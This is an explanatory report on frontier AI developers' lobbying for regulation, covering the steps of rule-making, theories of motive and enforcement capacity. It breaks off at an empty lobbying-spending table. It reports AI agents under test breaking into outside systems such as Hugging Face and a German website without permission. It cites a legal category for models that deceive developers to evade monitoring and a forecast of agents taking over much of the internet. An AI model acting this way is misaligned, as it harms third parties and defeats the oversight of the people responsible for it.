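# How frontier AI companies lobby for regulation, and how governments' capacity shapes its speed and enforcement

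## The companies, the regulators and the steps by which a rule is made

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Several now ask governments for binding rules on their own work. They also lobby over what the rules contain, which government writes them and when they take effect. Lobbying means any organised attempt to influence the people who make or apply rules, whether through meetings, testimony, letters, draft text or campaign money.

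In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Nearly ten weeks later California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without proper safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

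These two events are consistent, because a company can want a law and still dislike a lawsuit. No court has yet tested California's claims. But asking for regulation commits a company to little if nobody can enforce the result. How much the request matters therefore depends partly on the government's money, staff, expertise, access to information, legal authority and independence, which together are called governance capacity.

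### The companies and the summer of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earn most of their money by selling access to their AI, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI made its request, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Google and Meta are much older firms that earn most of their money from advertising. The fifth company, xAI, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX and changes its name often. It was called SpaceXAI this autumn when Musk agreed to rename it SpaceXSI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

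The five companies don't lobby as a bloc. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that when the European Union offered a voluntary code of practice as a way to show compliance with its AI Act, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it and Meta signed none. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Trade associations also speak for groups of technology companies, sometimes more bluntly than any one member would.

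The politics changed over the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test at several companies (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser) reached external computer systems without permission. The best known target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July. Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its own by 9 September. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later spoke of incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta too. Laboratories paused some of their work, and Lehane promised that OpenAI would slow or stop again if it could not make a system safe enough.

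Until then, loss of control over an AI system had been mostly a forecast, but now there were named victims. In August a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll is weak evidence of demand for safety rules in particular, because data centres raise local grievances about power and land as much as worries about AI.

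### What each public body can compel

Congress can pass a statute that binds every developer in the United States, and it can subpoena testimony and documents. It has not yet passed a law on frontier models. Such a law could also preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. Stricter state laws would survive if the federal law set a minimum standard (a floor), but not if it set a maximum (a ceiling). The July version of the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on frontier safety, would have barred states from imposing new duties in three areas, including incident reporting. Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two authors, proposed in November to turn that clause into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

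The White House directs the federal agencies and bargains with companies, but it cannot pass a statute. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off certain broadband grants to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, responded that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The executive can act faster against a single company. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic in June 2026, after a dispute over its models and the Pentagon.

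State legislatures can bind companies that do business in their states, as the California Legislature did in September 2025 with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Under this law, a large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a safety framework, which is its plan for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. State attorneys general enforce such laws. They can also issue subpoenas, sue under older statutes on unfair business practices, and ask courts to order changes to a company's daily work. For example, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its test environments (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026).

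The US federal body that knows most about frontier models has no regulatory powers. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the Commerce Department remade it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the change as a move away from the word "safety". In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported, and the centre became CAISSI, though CAISI is still the more familiar name. It tests models before and after release under agreements with developers, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). NIST's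 *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks as voluntary agreements, evaluations, voluntary standards and, abroad, guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". The same office therefore examines the companies and defends them against foreign regulators. Britain's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, also tests frontier models and has no regulatory powers.

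The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only specialist body here that can legally require companies to answer its questions. It oversees providers of general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models that can do many kinds of task. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents from these providers and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate a model itself. The Commission can also order corrections and impose fines, which Soares puts at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

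### One duty, seven steps

Suppose a legislature wants frontier developers to report any serious safety incident to a public office within 15 days. Before that duty changes what a company does, the issue has to reach the political agenda, someone has to draft a text, the legislature has to adopt it, and its start date has to arrive. Then an agency has to explain it, someone has to notice breaches, and someone has to punish them. A company can gain or lose at each step, and so can anyone who only wants more time.

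An accident is usually the main reason a subject reaches the agenda. Whoever describes the problem first then has an advantage, and OpenAI's request to Congress already included incident reporting. Officials can also keep a subject at the agenda stage by studying it. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October, has 120 days to make recommendations, and its remit includes how AI companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar. The study may be ordinary care, but it pushes any federal action that waits for the recommendations into 2027.

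Most of the substance gets settled in the drafting, because somebody has to define "incident". The California Legislature chose four kinds:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage;
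- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a break-in like the one at Hugging Face injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, it could count only under the last heading, and lawyers could argue for months about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and whether catastrophic risk had materially risen. Lehane proposed a different trigger. A company would have to give prompt written notice when its model, during development or evaluation, gets past another organisation's security without authorisation and materially accesses, alters or destroys what is inside. That wording fits the July case much better than California's does. The notice would go to the affected organisation, and the proposal doesn't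 mention a public office, though Lehane supports federal reporting of other serious incidents that OpenAI is still working to define.

Regulatory capture is the process by which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Offering a definition is not in itself capture, though people often suspect it at this point. A company's engineers know more about its models than legislators do, and a draft that ignored them would probably be worse. The danger comes when legislators lack the capacity to tell a good definition from one that is merely convenient for the company.

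A bill can stall at many points before it is adopted. In June 2026 two members of the House, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, released a 269-page draft on AI that, as a single bill, would have gone to as many as eight committees. They split it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In a state, a single letter can be enough to stop a bill. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, which is almost exactly the hypothetical duty here. It cleared a House committee without dissent. According to *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, though the letter may not have been the only cause.

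Pressure of this kind doesn't always work. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill at its hearing in March. It asked the governor for a veto in May, but he signed the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A law that has passed may not yet be enforceable. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could neither formally investigate a breach nor fine anyone for it. Companies can fairly say that they need time to prepare, but the models change in the meantime. The gap that forms when a technology changes faster than the law governing it is known as the pacing problem. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to consider each year, starting no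 later than January 2027, whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit. The department can only recommend changes, so only the legislature can update an outdated threshold.

Once a rule is written, someone has to decide what it covers. This autumn, some lawyers argued that the EU's AI Act applies only to models already on the market and so excludes models under test. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as Punto Informatico reported. Depending on which reading a court accepts, a reporting duty could cover the summer's incidents or exclude them all. In California, the state's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law or guidance document in place of the state's own reporting rules if its standards are at least substantially equivalent.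 A developer could then comply with California's law by following a federal text, and companies that helped shape that text would indirectly have shaped the state duty too. Nothing in the law suggests that legislators intended this as a loophole, and the equivalence test limits it.

Monitoring is the step at which a regulator's own staff and technical skill matter most. It is harder than it looks because SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so the deadline starts late, or never, for a company that watches its models badly. A company may also know about an incident and keep quiet. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks that the company's agents had hijacked a German website before the matter became public. It is not clear that they had to report it under California's definition. Outsiders can do little to check, since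 the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the public will get only an anonymised summary once a year. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents.

The last step is the penalty. In California, every frontier developer must report, but the penalty clause covers only the large ones. A court can impose at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the clause covers and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. Only the attorney general can bring the case. A company can delay at this stage by contesting subpoenas, answering them with little detail or litigating, and it can usually afford to do so for longer than the state can.

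### A rule, its wording and its enforcement

"The company supports regulation" can mean at least three things. The company may want a rule to exist. It may want a particular wording, with its own preferred scope, definitions and start date. Or it may want a public body to have the means and the will to enforce the rule, including against the company itself. A company can want one of these without the others. A public endorsement is evidence that it wants a rule, and a proposed amendment is evidence that it wants a particular wording. The best evidence that it wants enforcement is conduct, such as supporting a regulator's budget or fully answering a hard question.

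In its September post, OpenAI clearly asks for a rule and is fairly detailed about its wording. Lehane wants the duties to apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", not startups, and doesn't want them to become a policy on openly released models. He would rather have federal law require independent assessments than have states do so one by one. The post names no penalty and no agency that would impose one, perhaps only because it is short and leaves the subject to the longer blueprint it refers to.

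## Why a company would ask to be regulated

A company may ask for a rule because it expects to profit from it, fears a worse one, or thinks the rule is needed. Five explanations cover most of those offered by frontier developers and their critics. All five can be true of one company at once, but each implies somewhat different behaviour.

| Explanation | What the company would do if this were its main reason |
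|---|---|
| Advantage over rivals | Ask for duties that cost competitors more than they cost it, and ask while it is ahead |
| Heading off stricter or inconsistent law | Back a mild rule when a harsh one looks likely, and want it to displace other rules |
| Public trust and legal protection | Ask after a scandal or before a share sale, seek an official stamp of approval, and resist liability |
| A binding rule that lets all slow down together | Insist that the rule cover every serious competitor, and want penalties large enough to hold them to it |
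| Sincere concern about risk | Accept costs that no rival shares, and keep asking when the rule would hurt it |

### Advantage over rivals

Some economists have long suspected that industries seek regulation for their own benefit. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can give an industry things it can't get for itself, such as subsidies and barriers to new firms. The industry tends to get them because each firm has a great deal at stake, while the cost to any one voter is too small to notice. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the theory to AI and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

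Stigler mostly treated an industry as one interest, but Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how one firm can gain at the expense of others. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large firm's cost of serving each customer and $3 to its smaller rivals' cost. The rivals raise their prices or serve fewer people, and the market price rises by, say, $2. The large firm then makes $1 more per customer, even though the rule raised its own costs. It doesn't have to drive its rivals out of business, or sell at a loss for a while as a firm does when it tries to ruin them with low prices.

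Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies this idea to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The Italian newspaper argues that a company's self-imposed restraint becomes an advantage only once the state extends it to everyone else. But the theory also requires the duty to burden rivals more than it burdens Anthropic, and it's not obvious that hosting evaluators would be harder for Google.

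In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described how groups with different motives can support the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day each week. A politician could give the bootleggers what they wanted and justify it with the Baptists' moral arguments. Il Foglio commented that in AI the preacher and the bootlegger are the same person. If so, we can infer little about a company's sincerity from the fact that it would profit from a rule, or about the rule's merits from the company's sincerity.

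### What a fixed cost does, and what a threshold changes

Suppose, for illustration, that a safety law costs each company it covers $20 million a year for testers, security staff, lawyers and reports. A company with $70 billion in revenue would spend about 0.03% of it on compliance, and a company with $500 million would spend 4%. If both had a 10% profit margin, the law would take 0.3% of the larger company's profit and 40% of the smaller one's. The largest developers are now roughly the size of the larger company. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, cited a report that Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue projected over a year) had reached $65 billion.

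OpenAI made this argument itself in a 2025 letter to California's governor, when it wanted fewer state requirements: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". A year later it asked California to go beyond SB 53 and require monitoring of models during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares the two positions. In it, Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, says the stricter duties could create a "moat" around established developers if they came to apply to more companies, though he thinks the protections might still be necessary.

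Laws usually spare small firms this cost by setting a threshold. SB 53's heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue, so a startup with $20 million pays none of it. But a developer that crosses the threshold takes on the whole cost at once. In the example, it owes nothing at $499 million and the full 4% at $501 million. It might respond by growing more slowly or by selling itself to a larger competitor.

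The step matters less to a firm that is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue run rate in August was more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. A developer that grew sevenfold from $500 million would have $3.5 billion in revenue within a year, and $20 million would then be about 0.6% of it. A specialist that grew 10% a year from the same starting point would still be paying more than 2% of its revenue six years later. The threshold is therefore an answer to the charge that SB 53 crushes startups, but it helps a middle-sized company less.

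Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that as the frontier moves, a computing-power threshold set at today's frontier will come to cover ordinary models, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Ball would rather have the law regulate companies than models. SB 53 partly does this by adding a revenue test to its computing-power test.

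The example also assumes that the cost is fixed, but some of it isn't. OpenAI said that the safeguards it added after its agents broke into Hugging Face had delayed its research and "require meaningful compute". Monitoring presumably costs more for a bigger training run, so the developers with the largest runs would pay the most. A law that mainly requires monitoring might therefore not favour big companies the way one that mainly requires paperwork would.

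Newcomers also face barriers other than regulation. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly even without any rules, because training one is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on training, the $20 million of compliance costs would add 2%. Vipra and Korinek worried that producers might lobby strategically to deter new entrants, but they concluded that leading developers may need regulation similar to that of public utilities because competition would not discipline them.

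### Concentration after Europe's data protection law

Economists have measured how the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected competition. The law took effect in May 2018 and restricted what companies could do with personal data. Most websites rely on outside vendors for services such as advertising and audience measurement, and these vendors often handle visitors' data. Websites that feared a fine therefore had a reason to drop some vendors.

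*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the law took effect, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and the relative concentration of the vendor market rose by 17%. The increase came mainly from vendors that use personal data, and from larger relative shares for vendors owned by Google and Facebook. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law to six months after it. It found that every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less and so gained market share in advertising and analytics.

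This is decent evidence that a costly rule can help the biggest firms, at least for a time. In the first study, the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, although they lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Both studies measure how many websites a vendor reached, not its revenue. The GDPR also applied to firms of nearly every size, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of a law that exempts everyone below $500 million.

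They are even weaker evidence of motive. Google and Facebook had lobbied against parts of the GDPR while the EU was writing it. In 2019, after the law had taken effect, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg urged other countries to adopt similar rules. A rule can evidently favour large companies that never asked for it, and a company can come to support a rule once it has paid the cost of complying.

### Stricter law, public trust and Philip Morris

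A company that expects regulation anyway may prefer to ask for a version it can accept. It may also want one national rule in place of many state ones. This explanation fits some of the record of OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and praised it only later. It fits Anthropic less well. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which would have ended the problem of inconsistent state laws. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times, arguing, in Reason's account, that a patchwork of rules was better than none. Reason took the article as an attempt to put obstacles in his rivals' way, but a company that mainly wanted uniform law would not have opposed the moratorium.

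A company might also want oversight because it can offer protection in court. Ball, a policy researcher, proposes that private bodies licensed by the government certify developers that volunteer for it. In return, the developers would be protected from tort liability (civil claims for damages) when customers misuse their models. Ball defends this exchange as a way to make a voluntary scheme attractive. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) criticizes Amodei's September essay for never mentioning product liability, which would grow with the harm a product does, while an audit is a fixed cost that Anthropic could easily afford. The omission may reflect a preference for audits over liability, but an essay on the pace of research need not cover every kind of law.

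Asking for regulation may also improve the public's opinion of the industry. Amodei has called the public's distrust of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust", and a company about to sell shares has a reason to look responsible.

President Trump responded to the September essay by asking when in the history of business an industry's leaders had sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* Perhaps they never have, but Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, asked for cigarettes to be regulated, and the company did well enough afterwards.

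In the 1990s Philip Morris fought attempts by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate tobacco. By the early 2000s it supported FDA regulation, and it backed the law that Congress passed in 2009 to give the agency that power. The major public health groups also supported the law, which made it a textbook case of Yandle's coalition. Philip Morris's main competitors, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it. Philip Morris sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States, and critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because its restrictions on advertising and new products would make it harder for anyone to take customers from the leading brand.

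McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco*, studied internal company documents released through litigation. They searched the archive for terms such as "FDA" and "regulatory strategy", then used the results to guide further searches. They found that Philip Morris's support for regulation was part of a wider effort to repair its image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale. The company hoped regulation would make it look legitimate and help it in lawsuits.

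The study is unusually direct evidence about motive, and it mostly supports the explanation that companies seek regulation to gain trust and legal protection. It came out four years before the law passed, so it can't show the law's effects. Its keyword search may also have missed relevant documents that didn't match the search terms.

The text of the 2009 law suggests that Philip Morris had more than one motive. The law forbade the FDA to ban cigarettes or cut their nicotine to zero, which protected the whole industry from the harshest outcome. It also funded the FDA's tobacco work with fees that rise with market share, so Philip Morris pays the most, and the fees did not raise its rivals' relative costs. The company also opposed some uses of the FDA's new powers. In 2015 it joined its competitors in suing the agency over guidance on when a change to a label or to the quantity in a package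 requires new approval. A judge agreed with the companies about labels and with the FDA about quantities.

Cigarettes are a poor match for AI in one respect, because Philip Morris already knew how its product harmed people, while frontier developers are asking for rules mostly about harms that have not happened yet. The developers' leaders may fear those harms as much as anyone does.

### Slowing down together

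A company may also want the state to solve a problem that the company can't solve alone. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down for safety or to race. The payoffs below are invented and stand for everything a company cares about, from profit to the chance of a disaster. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
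| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a simple model, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race, and a higher score is a better outcome. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. B faces the same choice, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both slowed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the standard name for this problem to describe the developers' position in July. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a petition accepting that no laboratory could slow alone under "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the petition's language.

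If the state catches a company racing with probability *p* and imposes a penalty of *F*, racing is worth 4 − *pF* against a company that slows and 2 − *pF* against one that races. Slowing is worth 3 and 1, respectively, so it is the better choice whatever the other company does when *pF* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 10 and a 5% chance of detection, *pF* is 0.5 and both companies still race. With a 20% chance, *pF* is 2, so both slow, get 3 each, and avoid the penalty.

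So a purely selfish company could want a rule that threatens to punish it. The threat is worth 1 to each company, because it moves them from the bottom right of the table to the top left. But this works only if the state can carry out the threat. If regulators never detect racing, *p* is zero and no fine is large enough. If the law caps the fine too low, even perfect detection won't deter racing. Under a cap of $1 million per violation, like SB 53's, racing is still worthwhile for any company that expects to gain more than that from the violation. A company can gain some public trust as soon as a governor signs a bill, but the bill won't slow its competitors until someone can enforce it.

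Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) is the best-known statement of this motive by a company leader. In January, in a passage Lockwood quotes, he had written that the commercial race was making it harder to work on controlling AI systems and that "the only solution is legislation". The September essay gave two reasons for urgency: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. Il Foglio fairly objected that he did not explain how he reached that forecast.

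Amodei's plan had three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. With government support, developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei argued that even an extra year or two spent making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk.

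The essay closely matches the game, since it blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile article, quotes a passage in which Amodei calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method, because it also covers those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A company that wanted only to look good would have less reason to care whether the rules covered uncooperative companies.

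American antitrust law gives companies a further reason to involve the government. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to slow their products down could look like a restriction on output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts condemn a bare restriction on output without weighing its benefits, so a good safety reason might not save the agreement. The law firm thinks a court would see an agreement to fund safety research jointly, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently. But that agreement would leave each developer as free to race as before. Amodei has therefore suggested government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies asked whether a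 waiver would strengthen the largest firms. It might, because competitors allowed to discuss how fast to move could also discuss prices. A statute that sets the limits itself would avoid that danger because the companies would not need to negotiate them with each other.

The argument depends mostly on the payoffs, which could be wrong. The lone racer's payoff might be 2.5 instead of 4, for example, because winning the race brings a serious risk of losing control of the winning system. Each company would then prefer to slow down if it trusted the other to slow down, and to race if it didn't. Penalties would matter less, and reliable information would matter more. Outside evaluators could be enough if each company believed their reports about the other. With the original payoffs, evaluators alone would not change either company's choice, because a company that knows its competitor is slowing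 down still does better by racing.

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks the real situation is closer to the original game. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

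Violations would also be hard to detect. Amodei wants an eventual "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, modelled on Cold War missile treaties. Satellites can count missiles, but The New Indian Express observes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The two-company game also leaves out developers beyond the law's reach. The same article describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which one possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the follower sprints. An American penalty can't change a Chinese developer's payoffs. Amodei proposes to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking an agreement with Beijing, but nobody yet knows whether the two policies can work together.

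### The moat charge and the replies

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, has been the most persistent critic of the companies' requests. His remark that OpenAI and Anthropic are a "duopoly" was originally about restrictions on Chinese models, which the administration was debating in July 2026, though it is often taken as a verdict on safety rules. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that Sacks accused the two companies of trying to eliminate open-source competition. By August he was making the broader charge that Anthropic used fear to obtain rules that only it could easily follow. In September he accused the developers of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could form a cartel.

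Amodei had replied in August, in a post on X, that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". He cited the revenue threshold in SB 53 and Anthropic's objection to the lower threshold in SB 1047, an earlier California bill. The testing Anthropic has urged on the federal government would also be stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones. These are good answers to the claim that Anthropic wants to burden startups, since a company with that aim would have welcomed the lower threshold.

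They are weaker as answers about large competitors. Townhall names Meta as the rival most exposed to the rules Amodei wants, and says that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so a fixed compliance cost would have little effect on it. The greater threat is what a rule might require. Ball notes that developers of open models often can't monitor how people use them, and that anyone with the weights can strip out the safeguards, frequently at little cost. A duty to monitor use, or to guarantee that safeguards stay in place, could therefore rule out open release, and no revenue threshold would help. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks. Whether such rules are possible for the most capable models is partly a technical question, and the whole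 moat charge may depend on the answer.

A limit on how fast models improve raises a similar problem. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and a leader might like everyone to hold their positions. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure and a follower's scores 80. If the law limits both to 10 points a year and both improve by that much, the follower never catches up. If the law limits only the leader and the follower improves by 20 points a year, they are level after two years. In his August post, Amodei favours the second design, which would constrain only the very best models, and says it "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs". In his September essay, he says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both statements could be true if he meant that the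 leaders would keep their positions relative to each other while losing ground to those behind. But the statements recommend the policy to different audiences, and legislators would have to choose which design to put in a bill.

Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, defends regulation by analogy with restaurants. San Francisco's restaurants must obey food safety rules, which large chains probably find easier than small ones do, and the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This shows that rules and competition can coexist. But the analogy is weaker for AI, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and an industry with five leading companies has less competition to lose.

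Metcalf discusses the general worry about AI safety and regulatory capture in a 2025 paper. That worry is greater where the regulator is weak. Dickinson cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who argues that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate new technologies comprehensively, and so turn to the regulated industry for guidance. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should mostly leave AI to general law, such as negligence law. But the lack of expertise could equally be a reason to hire more engineers. Negligence law also mostly acts after someone has been harmed, which is a serious drawback if the harm is a catastrophe.

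### Observations that would separate the motives

The timing of a company's request is a poor guide to its motive. OpenAI asked California for a stricter law about a month after the Hugging Face break-in. A company would have done that whether it was frightened, worried about its reputation, or worried about a harsher bill.

Costs that a company bears alone are more informative about its motives. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) gives more credit to the parts of Amodei's plan that bind Anthropic than to those that bind its competitors, on the economists' principle that a signal is credible when it is costly to send. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or part of its lead. He also announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least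 six weeks, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). In the two-company game, a company that slows down alone gets the worst payoff, so the delay is evidence against the theory that Anthropic wants only to burden others. But Anthropic may still have wanted to win public trust. Outsiders can't tell what the six weeks cost, and the company was going public at about that time, when a reputation for care is worth money. Karpf remarks that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale.

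Another sign of sincerity is whether a company's view stays the same when its rank changes. Amodei asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023, when OpenAI was the clear market leader, and he asks for something similar now that Anthropic is in front. That consistency is some evidence that he is sincere. Future tests need some care, because a company that falls behind would benefit from a limit on leaders. Supporting a limit goes against a company's interest only if it leads and the limit applies to leaders, or if it trails and the limit applies equally to everyone.

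The kind of penalty a company prefers could reveal why it wants regulation. A fixed fine, like a fixed compliance cost, is trivial for a very large company but painful for a small competitor, while a fine set as a share of revenue removes that difference. A large company seeking an advantage should therefore prefer fixed fines. A company that needs its competitors to slow down should want fines large enough to deter the richest of them, even though it would face the same fines, and a regulator with enough staff to find violations. A company's position on liability could also indicate its motive. A company that wants legal protection will offer to accept inspection in exchange for immunity from lawsuits, while one mainly worried about harm has less reason to propose that exchange.

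Internal documents would be better evidence than any of this. Lawsuits had made Philip Morris's internal files public, so McDaniel and Malone could identify reasons the company wanted regulation that it had not given in public. No comparable archive exists for the frontier developers. If one appears, it will probably come from litigation such as California's case against OpenAI.

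## How the companies exert influence: money, information and people

Frontier developers' internal files are private, so the fullest regular record of their lobbying comes from their own disclosures. American law requires companies with their own federal lobbyists to report every quarter how much they spent, which subjects they raised, and which houses of Congress and agencies they contacted. Companies also try to influence rules through elections, the evidence officials rely on, and the people they hire, but the public can see much less of this activity.

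### Federal lobbying

The table gives each company's spending on federal lobbying in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from Axios (2025) and Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The figures for the first quarter of 2026 come from Fortune (2026) and the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group. Those for the second quarter come from Quartz (2026), and those for the third come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). A dash means these reports gave no exact figure.

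| Quarter | Meta | Google | Microsoft | Nvidia | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
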